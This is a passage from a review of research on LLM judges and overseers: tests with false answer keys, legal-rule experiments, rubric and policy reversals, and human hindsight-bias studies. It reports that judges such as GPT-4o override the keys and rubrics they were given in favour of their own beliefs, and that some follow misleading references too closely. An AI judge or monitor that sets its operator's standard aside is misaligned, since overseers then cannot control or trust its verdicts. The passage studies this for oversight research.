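| Qwen-2.5, 7B to 72B | 23.7 to 24.2 | 42.3 to 57.6 | 15.0 to 7.3 | 23.3 to 16.2 |
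| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 30.8 to 27.6 | 48.0 to 41.1 | 19.5 to 13.6 | 27.4 to 23.9 |
| Qwen-3, 4B to 30B | 23.7 to 28.9 | 44.3 to 49.3 | 11.9 to 13.0 | 23.2 to 28.4 |
| Qwen-3 thinking, 4B to 30B | 14.6 to 7.2 | 40.0 to 13.8 | 3.4 to 1.9 | 10.5 to 3.8 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 37.3 to 2.8 | 48.7 to 2.3 | 27.1 to 0.4 | 32.8 to 2.4 |

If capacity means the number of parameters, the claim holds. The gap shrank with size in Llama 3.1, grew in the ordinary Qwen-3 models, and did both in Qwen-2.5. But the claim doesn't fit the last two rows. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on every dataset and even smaller with plausible swaps. In the thinking versions of Qwen-3, the larger model had the smaller gap on all four datasets, so within that family, size helped only when the model also reasoned at length.

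Thinking did less for the smaller model than for the larger one. On science questions, it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's gap by only about four points, but the model's main error changed from failing answers that matched a false key to passing true answers that the key ruled out. Without thinking, the model passed 18% of the answers that matched the false key and failed 91% of the true ones. With thinking, it passed 93% of the matching answers and failed 24% of the true ones.

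GPT-5's result shows that a model can know a good deal of science and still grade by a key that gets the science wrong. Before the test, the researchers had each judge answer the questions itself. On science, GPT-4o's answer disagreed with the original key 96 times in 1,000 and GPT-5's 100 times, so the two models knew about the same number of answers. In the two-factor calculation, false entries therefore contradicted their beliefs about equally often, and the difference in their gaps must come almost entirely from how often each overrode the key when it disagreed. GPT-5 is newer, was trained differently, and reasons before it answers, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

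Even GPT-5's few errors weren't all cases of overriding the key. With science keys swapped for wrong answers, it accepted about 8% of the true answers that contradicted the key. But it also accepted about 5% of the false answers when the key was right, and its knowledge is very unlikely to have caused those errors.

### Which false entries judges resist

Judges resisted random false entries much more than plausible ones. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible replacement is Jens Lehmann, another leading goalkeeper, and the random one is Joyce John II, who has no connection with football. On science questions, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points with random entries and 22.0 with plausible ones. Mistakes in real answer keys are usually plausible, so the smaller gap is probably the better guide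 to ordinary use.

Both kinds of entry contradict the same true answer, so how strongly the model believes that answer can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues think random entries create a greater conflict. A marker who treated the key as evidence would behave the same way, because an absurd entry suggests that the key is faulty.

This may also partly explain why the gaps were especially large on science questions. The researchers matched each random replacement to the original by type, such as person or date. But many science answers are common nouns like "volcanoes", which fit none of these types, so some replacements may have been the wrong kind of thing. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4o's gap was also widest on science when the entries were plausible. Lee and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are fixed especially firmly in models because they are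 precise and don't change.

In another version of the test, the false entry was the name of either a very famous or a very obscure person, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. The famous replacements included Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, and the obscure ones included Jeong Ji-u as the father of the politician Ramkarpal Singh. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names.

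Popularity here means how well known the false answer is, whereas Jeripity Venkata's page views measured how well known the question's subject was. A model may therefore reject an answer-key entry either because it knows who starred in *The Elephant Man* or because it knows enough about Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he didn't. A model with wider knowledge would more often have the second reason, even on questions it can't answer.

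FreshQA labels facts by whether they never change, change slowly or change fast. Judges accepted false entries in the answer key most readily for fast-changing facts. Their knowledge of these facts is probably weaker, and trusting the key is reasonable when a model's information may be out of date. This is reassuring for operators whose keys contradict a model only because the world has changed since its training.

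### Keys rewritten to match the judge

To confirm that stored knowledge caused the errors, Lee and colleagues ran a control using the questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key. When they replaced the key's entry with the judge's answer, the accuracy gap on NQ-Open fell to nearly zero. They conclude that the earlier errors came from a conflict with stored knowledge, not from difficulty with the task, because judges can mark properly when the key agrees with them.

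The control doesn't quite establish this. On these questions, the original key contradicts the judge. A judge that overrides any key it disagrees with should therefore grade badly with the original entries and well with its own answers, making the gap strongly negative. For example, if GPT-4o had treated these original entries as it treated random science swaps, its gap would have been around −49 points. A gap near zero means the judges graded about equally well with a key they disagreed with and one they agreed with.

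There are two likely explanations. The judges had missed the expected answer, so they may not have held these beliefs firmly and may have given them up easily. Or there may often have been no real disagreement. In the paper's example, the question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The key has "separationism" and GPT-4o had answered "secularism", and a judge could reasonably accept either.

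The control does rule out the possibility that replacing an entry disrupts marking whatever the replacement is. The evidence from popular names and changing facts, along with the judges' written explanations, better supports the role of stored knowledge. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had marked correctly under the standard prompt but wrongly when it reasoned first. In all 50, it had appealed to its own knowledge. In one case, the key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the candidate's answer matched the key but that the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate wrong. These cases can't show how common such reasoning is, because the researchers chose them from GPT-4o's errors.

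### Changing the prompt

An operator's easiest remedy is to rewrite the prompt, and Lee and colleagues tried several versions on GPT-4o. One warned the judge that the key might differ from its own knowledge and told it to mark by the key alone. This reduced the gap on science questions with random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. It also narrowed the gap on the other datasets, but the gap remained large. Adding worked examples with false keys barely changed the gap on science questions with random swaps (49.2 points) and slightly widened it for plausible swaps.

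Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the judge to reason in writing before giving a verdict, raised the gap on science questions to 66.2 points when the swapped-in entries were random, but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 when they were plausible. Taking a majority vote over several chains of thought lowered the gap for plausible entries further, to 11.8, but the gap for random entries was still 65.4.

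A gap of 66.2 means that accuracy with the swapped key was below 34%. Marking every answer wrong would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must have accepted many true answers that the key ruled out, at least 32% of them compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt. Reasoning seems to have moved it from rejecting everything towards replacing the key's answer with its own. On PopQA, however, the reasoning prompt lowered the gap for both kinds of swap, from 27.1 to 15.7 and from 10.9 to 2.3.

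Training a model to reason evidently has a different effect from asking an ordinary model to reason. On random swaps, where reasoning made GPT-4o worse, the large thinking version of Qwen-3 had a much smaller gap than its ordinary counterpart. Prompt wording can also unintentionally widen the gap. With a grading template from an earlier study, GPT-4o's gap on science was 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones, both well above the figures for the OpenAI template.

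### One conflict in five tasks

Lee and colleagues varied the key but kept the task the same. In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues did the reverse, putting the same contradictions into five different tasks:

- copying out the sentence in a passage that answers a question
- answering from the passage alone
- ignoring the passage and answering from stored knowledge
- combining the passage with stored knowledge and giving both answers
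- reading two passages that disagree and reporting both answers

The questions came from datasets in which each question has at least two answers with real support. For example, according to one source, most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while another lists IT, medicine and engineering. The answer the model believed became its stored answer, and the other became the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o then wrote an implausible contradiction for each question.

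The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models. The table shows how one of the open models, Qwen2.5-14B, scored on the first three tasks. The copying score measures the overlap in wording with an acceptable sentence, and the other two scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
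| Copy the sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage alone | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Ignore the passage | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Contradictions between the text and the model's memory hurt performance only when the model had to answer a question, whichever source it was supposed to use. Sun and colleagues conclude that differences in the tasks partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether models trust text or memory.

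Models relied on the passage more when the prompt explained why the passage's answer was right or repeated the passage. Adding the explanation raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 70.2 to 85.5 when it had to use the passage, but cut it from 25.7 to 4.1 when it had to ignore the passage. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the explained version worked about as well or better, and it distracted models less when they were supposed to ignore the passage. When models made mistakes in tasks that called for both answers, they tended to give the answer that appeared more often. An operator might therefore get better marking by stating a disputed key entry more than once, although the study didn't test this with judges.

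More forceful instructions did not reliably raise scores. The researchers gave two of the smaller models weak, neutral and strong versions of the same instruction. In the strong version, the model "MUST strictly and exclusively" use a given source. Between the neutral and strong versions, Mistral-7B's average score rose slightly, from 46.5 to 49.5, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 44.5 to 30.8. In both models, the conflicts caused the same pattern of errors whatever the wording.

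### A warning about stronger judges

*Task Matters* used only GPT-4o as a judge. Sun and colleagues tried several grading prompts and kept the one whose grades best matched people's. It told GPT-4o not to fact-check and to assume that the reference answer was correct. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement score with human markers was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the markers themselves. The difference probably amounts to three or four extra disagreements, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o overrides a key. The toothache case is a clear enough example of GPT-4o doing so, and Lee and colleagues' much larger test found the same fault in the same model.

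The paper warns that frontier models may show this bias more strongly. It tested no stronger judge, and infers this from how GPT-5.2 answered questions. One reason it gives is that GPT-5.2 had the largest number of stable beliefs, with 7,250 questions passing the researchers' check, compared with 177 to 6,217 for the other models. More stable beliefs create more chances for a conflict with the answer key, but they don't show how the model would resolve one.

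The other reason is that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most when it was supposed to ignore a plausible passage. But it fell because the model followed the passage, and a judge with the same weakness would follow an answer key too readily rather than override it. The fall was steep partly because GPT-5.2 started so high. Its accuracy after the fall, 33.7%, was still higher than that of four of the five smaller models.

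The result that does support the warning is that GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when it had to rely only on an implausible passage. The paper calls this the largest such loss among its models, but its results show that Qwen2.5-14B lost about 46 points. So GPT-5.2 has the problem, but there is no sign that its problem is worse than that of a much smaller model.

### Absurd text and plausible text

The two papers seem to disagree, since Lee and colleagues describe judges that rely too much on their own knowledge, while GPT-5.2 often relied too much on a passage in Sun and colleagues' tests. Part of the reason is that a test of marking by an answer key can reveal only the first fault. Following the key is always right in Lee and colleagues' test, so a judge that followed any text it was given would get full marks. Sun and colleagues also included tasks in which following the text was wrong.

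The papers agree that models resist absurd text. Judges resisted random key entries more than plausible ones, and GPT-5.2 resisted implausible passages whether or not it was supposed to use them. A model would behave this way if it gave too much weight to how believable a text is and too little to its purpose. Such a model would override an absurd key it should apply and accept a plausible passage it should ignore.

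GPT-5 did much better than this at grading, and the nature of the task may be part of the reason. Checking whether an answer matches a short entry in the answer key is closer to copying than to answering a question, and contradictions did no harm in the copying task. That can't be the only reason, since GPT-4o graded badly on the same task.

Models' answers also depend heavily on which source they are told to prioritize. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models false passages about news events. On events from before its knowledge cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers when it was free to give the answer it believed, and 74.8% when the prompt asked it to check the passage and then answer from it. It lost 552 correct answers under the second prompt, but recovered 546 of them when a third prompt warned that passages might mislead and told it to prefer its own knowledge.

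GPT-5.2 did much worse when Sun and colleagues told it to ignore passages. Their prompt gave no reason to distrust the passages, and the answers in them had real support, so GPT-5.2 may have reconsidered its belief instead of reporting it. Explaining what a text is for, or why it is unreliable, might work better than just telling the model to use or ignore it.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found similar switching in judges, including GPT-5.5. When the judges used a record with gaps to check whether documents were up to date, they missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. When the prompt described the record as incomplete or less authoritative, GPT-5.5 and a Gemini model caught most or all of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. They seem to have switched from one source to the other rather than weighing them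 case by case. The study used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed smaller effects.

### Newer judges and false solutions

Among tests on models newer than GPT-5, the closest to Lee and colleagues' comes from physics teaching. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution containing simple changes, such as a reversed sign or a number ten times too large.

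Error is the average distance between a model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. When the models graded without a solution, error ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The correct solution lowered it for every model. The false solution raised it to 0.22 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 0.38 for both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1.

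Yeadon and colleagues regard this deference to a false solution as a serious weakness, because they want the physics marked correctly. Lee and colleagues would count the same behaviour as correct marking, and by their standard the physics judges did not follow the false solution closely enough. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the models withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks when the solution was false, so they still gave at least 40% of the marks to answers that contradicted it.

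That looks much less obedient than GPT-5, but the physics prompt left more room for discretion. Models had to compare each answer with the solution, but also credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. Some questions carried marks for both the working and the result. The models also had to return a mark without written reasoning, which may have reduced the advantage that GPT-5 and the thinking models had.

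The physics results don't settle whether knowledge makes judges less obedient. Gemini 3 Pro graded most accurately when it had no solution to consult and followed false solutions least, as the pessimistic view predicts. But Grok 4.1 was the second most accurate without a solution, and it followed false solutions most.

Judges seem to override ordinary answer keys only occasionally. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error, an override in which the judge passed an answer that didn't match the reference but fitted another reading of a vague question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 responses, although Gemini sometimes drew on outside knowledge. Neither study deliberately made the key contradict the judge, so we can infer little from these low rates about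 what the judges would do with a false entry.

Trusting the reference too much also causes errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 624 answers marked against reference answers. Five of the verdicts were too lenient and 66 too strict, mostly because the references were incomplete. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' actions, describes cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted a flaw when it had no reference but excused it when given one. Supplying a reference also reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

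GPT-5.5, the newest judge in any of these studies, was tested only on checking documents. There doesn't yet seem to be a swapped-key test of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the best evidence that a knowledgeable model can grade by a key it disbelieves still comes from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

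## How models apply written rules they would not have chosen

Most overseers work from rubrics, content policies and other rules, which can't be true or false in the way an answer key can. But a rule can still require a verdict the overseer wouldn't have chosen. For instance, a moderation model might lean towards removing a post that the policy allows, or a grader might favour long answers when its rubric rewards short ones. An overseer that overrode such a rule would be acting on a preference rather than a factual belief, so the results with false answer keys may not apply.

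Preferences are also harder to measure. Lee and colleagues could have each judge answer the questions first to see where it disagreed with the answer key. The main studies of rules had no similar step, so it is often unclear whether a rule conflicted with the model's preferences.

### Precedent and sympathy

Judges sometimes have to apply law they dislike, and legal scholars have tested in experiments whether they do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with GPT-4o. In the original experiment, Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges, and later 91 students, an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The question was whether the prosecution also had to prove that he had directed his help specifically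 towards the crimes.

GPT-4o decided four versions of the case, 25 times each. The precedent favoured either upholding the conviction or reversing it, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who later helped lead a reconciliation commission or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The difference between the defendants was meant to be legally irrelevant.

When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and in 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. The students upheld it about 91% of the time in both versions. The judges upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but only 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. The groups differed less when the precedent favoured reversal. Overall, precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy swayed the judges, who showed no significant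 tendency to follow precedent.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. An operator who relies on an overseer's explanations could similarly fail to notice when the overseer overrides a written rule.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Only about eight judges considered each version, and the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so they could depart from it. The precedent and the trial judgment were also too long for GPT-4o, which had to work from its own summaries of them. Still, Posner and Saran got broadly similar results from other leading models.

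### A cap on damages

Sometimes the law itself seems unfair. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-5 on such a case, which Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A woman was badly injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court awarded her $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

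Their answer was supposed to depend on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived, and the accident always happened in the other state. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

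GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on either. The table shows the percentage of judges who followed the law in each version, calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

| Court and correct result | Injured woman more sympathetic | Driver more sympathetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, cap applies | 33% | 100% |
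| Wyoming, no cap | 100% | 75% |
| South Dakota, cap applies | 18% | 33% |
| South Dakota, no cap | 54% | 75% |

The individual percentages are unreliable because the groups were small. But over the whole experiment, the law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, and only 31% of the judges applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny an injured person full compensation. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's standard, as we would expect if a looser standard gives judges more room to reach the result they prefer.

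Newer models followed rules more strictly. Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, and only older models without reasoning training did worse than the judges, by a small margin. Some models avoided the cap much as the judges did, including GPT-4o, which had ignored sympathy in the war crimes case. GPT-4o also overrode false answer keys far more often than GPT-5 did, so the two kinds of test gave consistent results for these two models.

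It is also unclear how much the law conflicted with GPT-5's preferences. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that judicial opinions teach models the "official story" of law, in which judges simply apply the rules. If so, a model told to act as a judge may follow the law because it has learned that judges do so, and it may have no strong preference to set aside. An overseer would have a harder task if its training inclined it against the policy it had to apply.

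### Changing the rule and keeping the case

Testing whether an overseer is controllable requires changing the standard it is told to apply. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the human participants balanced the two.

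This favours the optimistic view, since the same models could decide by either standard and mostly kept the other from affecting their decisions. However, an operator may want a model to balance the two. Prompting the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained much more rigid than people.

Content moderation needs the same kind of control, because platforms revise their policies often. Some classifiers therefore read the policy each time they judge a post. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the operator's written policy along with the content to label. The operator can then change the policy without retraining the model, but this only helps if the new wording changes the verdicts.

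In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical rubrics. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with criteria written by clinicians, and had a small model rewrite criteria to mean the opposite. The judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, marked the same response against both the original and the reversed criteria. It reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

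These figures probably make the judge look less controllable than it was, because a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Suppose one criterion requires a response to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed version requires it to advise against seeing one. A response that doesn't mention doctors should fail both. The researchers checked the rewritten criteria by hand, but this problem can arise even when the wording is right.

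In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in 37.7% of 493 cases, so it often failed to track the response, as well as the rubric. They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rubric alone, and it did better than chance. This may be partly because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it is a reason to check that a judge is comparing the response with the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to how well current frontier models follow a changed policy.

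### When the guidance leads a judge astray

Psychologists use "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty informed people have in judging as they would without their information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, borrow the phrase for nearly the opposite fault, in which the guidance given to a judge leads it astray. They describe five biases. Three can arise when a judge has a reference answer or background material:

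- Format bias: the judge favours a response that looks like the reference, whatever its quality.
- Solution fixation: it penalises a valid solution for differing from the reference.
- Stereotype amplification: details in the material, such as a character's background, bring out the judge's stereotypes.

The other two come from rubrics:

- Criteria loopholes: the judge overlooks faults that the rubric doesn't mention.
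- Criteria entanglement: it gives similar scores on every criterion, even when a response is clearly weaker on some.

The researchers built a test called ComplexEval to measure these effects. Its first part has 1,056 pairs of responses across 12 kinds of task, with one response in each pair better than the other. An AI model edited the worse response to exploit the reference or rubric while keeping the response's basic meaning. Judges then scored both responses with and without the reference or rubric. The table shows how accurately they identified the better response, in percent.

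| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.7 | 58.1 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 64.3 | 59.8 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 64.9 | 63.9 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

On the unedited pairs, references had improved every judge's accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and rubrics had helped all but one judge. On the edited pairs, both kinds of guidance made every judge less accurate. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable, and these models did lose more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts. But even with the misleading guidance, each reasoning model was more accurate than the ordinary model it was paired with. Most of the losses were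 small, since one point is about ten pairs. Only DeepSeek-R1 had a large loss, of 4.5 points, while o4-mini, the most accurate judge, lost a point or less.

The second part of ComplexEval tests each bias separately on 400 harder examples. In one task, judges had to find the mistake in an Olympiad maths solution, which ComplexEval then rewrote in the style of the official one. This misled GPT-4o-mini in 55% of the cases that counted, DeepSeek-V3 in 31% and DeepSeek-R1 in 32%, so reasoning was no clear disadvantage there. It was a disadvantage in creative writing, where edits that exploited a judge's bias towards the reference story raised the scores given by DeepSeek-V3 in 44% of cases and by DeepSeek-R1 in 53%.

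Judges also missed faults when they applied all the criteria in a long rubric at once. In role-play dialogues with 20 separate faults, they never found more than about 15. They could find more when they applied one criterion at a time, but then they reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

These judges relied too heavily on their guidance rather than overriding it, and missed things they might have noticed without it. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to imitate the reference or satisfy the rubric's literal wording, as the edited responses did.

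### Criteria that apply in order

Some rules also tell an overseer which considerations come first. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests whether judges can follow such an order when comparing two responses based on a supplied text. The benchmark has 2,000 response pairs from question answering and summarisation.

The judge must first check whether the text contains an answer. If it doesn't, a response that declines to answer is better than one that makes something up. If both responses give an answer, the judge should prefer the one whose claims the text supports. If both are equally well supported, the judge should prefer the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the shorter one.

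One question is who has the first pick in the NBA draft, and the source is an article about the 2015 draft. Both responses correctly name the Minnesota Timberwolves, but one should lose because it adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers' future picks that the article doesn't support. A judge that relied on its own knowledge would check whether the extra claim was true, but under the rule it only matters whether the article supports it. A judge that favored detail might also choose the longer response, although the rule puts support before completeness.

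The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1, reached 55.3% on a measure that rewards consistently correct choices. SFRJudge-70B, a model trained specifically for judging, reached 51.4%. Xu and colleagues also found that more reasoning could lower the judges' accuracy. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores don't show how many mistakes came from outside knowledge, a preference for certain kinds of answer, or misreading the text.

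### Terms that leave room for the judge

Even an overseer that tries to follow its rules exactly has to decide what they mean. Bagaria and colleagues illustrate their study with a patient whose blood pressure remains high on an ACE inhibitor, a common first treatment. The response being graded suggests adding 12.5 mg of the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide. To pass, it must include a standard second-line drug type and a correct starting dose "that aligns with guidelines".

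Suppose a rubric requires a response to follow treatment guidelines but doesn't name them, and the response recommends hydrochlorothiazide at 12.5 mg. One judge could accept any recognised guidelines and pass the response. Another could apply British guidelines, which prefer other diuretics, and fail it. Neither would be overriding the rubric, because it doesn't specify which guidelines to use. If the standard were an answer key that listed hydrochlorothiazide at 12.5 mg, both judges would have to pass the response, whatever they thought of the drug.

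Knowledge can affect an overseer's verdict even when the overseer has no objection to its standard. A judge that had learned only one country's guidelines would apply them without noticing that it had a choice. A better-informed judge would see more than one possible reading of the standard, and could ask the operator which to use or choose the one it preferred.

Some terms leave more room for interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has no sharp boundary. "Harmful" has both problems, since it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and none of these has a sharp boundary. They cite research in which different models applied incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when moderating content. A platform that changed models could therefore enforce a different policy even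 if its written rules stayed the same.

Models can disagree almost completely when no rule settles the question. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which five models advised whether to break a contract when a better opportunity came along and the other party could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. GPT-5 was as consistent here without an instruction as it was with one in the car accident case, so an operator who saw only identical verdicts couldn't tell whether they came from a rule or from the model's own view.

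Models can also be inconsistent about what words mean. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and did not match human judgments well. This matters because some judges already consult models about such questions. One US appeals judge asked models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case.

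More specific rubrics leave less room for a model's own judgment. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports Posner's observation that a model's marks will match a particular professor's approach more closely when the rubric is more structured. In the blood pressure example, naming the guidelines would remove the disagreement. But a detailed rubric can't cover every good or bad answer, and the judges in Li and colleagues' study tended to overlook faults that the rubrics left out.

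Drafters sometimes give judges discretion on purpose. South Dakota's standard lets a court weigh the connections between a case and each state, and Posner and Saran accept that some of the judges they counted as wrong may have been using that discretion properly. GPT-5 treated the standard as if it allowed only one result and received a perfect score for doing so.

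## Whether people and models can disregard what they know

Some standards require an overseer to leave something it knows out of its verdict. Suppose an AI agent installs a software update that passed every available check, and the update then deletes a customer's files. A monitor judging whether the agent's decision was reasonable must disregard the deletion, because the agent couldn't have foreseen it. The monitor can still accept that the files were deleted, but it must give the verdict it would have reached without knowing the outcome.

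Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people can disregard what they know, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models. In most of the experiments, the knowledge still affected the answers, even when people had money at stake or models had explicit instructions to ignore it.

### Judging the past in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Four groups each heard that a different outcome was the real one, while a fifth group heard no outcome. *Hindsight bias* explains that participants then gave a probability for each of the four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha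 victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had heard about, even when it was unlikely or the report was false. They also changed their view of which facts in the account mattered. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have if they hadn't been told the outcome, or as other people who hadn't been told it had answered. Participants overestimated how much they or the others would have known, and were largely unaware that the outcome had influenced them. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", which PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) defines as a tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable.

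FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, in which people try to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. After one of the failures, in 2025, the researchers concluded that the original work may not replicate well. Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many different settings, though, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the original stories.

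### Predicting people who know less

*The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested whether the bias disappears, as economists might expect, when people have money at stake, get feedback on their mistakes, or trade against less biased rivals. Fifty-one students at the Wharton business school read reports on eight real companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings. Two months later, other students read the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings included and guessed the first group's average prediction for each company, earning 25 cents for each guess within 10% of it. They also traded assets that paid a dividend equal to that average, so a trader who couldn't ignore the actual earnings would misprice the assets.

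Camerer and colleagues measured the curse of knowledge with an index:

w = (guess − first group's average prediction) ÷ (actual earnings − first group's average prediction)

A guess has w = 0 if the guesser ignores the actual earnings and w = 1 if the guesser treats them as something everybody knew. For example, Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, earned $3.66 a share in 1980. If the first group had predicted $3.40 on average, a guess of $3.53 would give w = 0.5.

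Another 32 students, at the University of Chicago, made the same guesses without trading. Their guesses were biased towards the actual earnings, and those who learned the right answer after each company did no better than the rest. The traders' guesses were about half as biased, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seemed to know that they were less biased and traded slightly more than their share, which probably helped to correct the others.

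Two other groups at Chicago guessed the average without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no consistent bias. This makes it fairly clear that the extra information caused the error and that the students could have done the task well without it.

People also fail to see this problem when they decide whose judgment to rely on. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006), 14 students had up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle. Another 99 students, about half of whom had seen the solution, predicted how long a randomly chosen solver would take. They earned one cent for each second they predicted, but nothing if they predicted a longer time than the solver took.

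Solvers spent an average of 422 seconds on the puzzle, counting eight who never solved it. Predictors who hadn't seen the solution guessed 281 seconds on average, and those who had seen it guessed 216. The informed predictors therefore made worse predictions and earned less ($1.46 compared with $1.77), though the earnings difference was only marginally significant.

Another 53 students could tie their pay to either an informed or an uninformed predictor. They expected informed predictors to earn more, and 33 of them chose one. Those 33 earned an average of $1.51, while the students who chose uninformed predictors earned $2.63. Much of this difference was due to luck in the pairings. When Loewenstein and colleagues redrew the pairings 1,000 times, the students who chose uninformed predictors earned more in 744 draws. The students' expectations matter more here than their earnings, because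 an operator who picks the best-informed model for every task may be making the same mistake. In a second experiment, almost a third of participants paid for information that made their predictions worse. Experience and feedback reduced the effect in a third experiment, although feedback had made no difference in the earlier study of company earnings.

### Judges and inadmissible evidence

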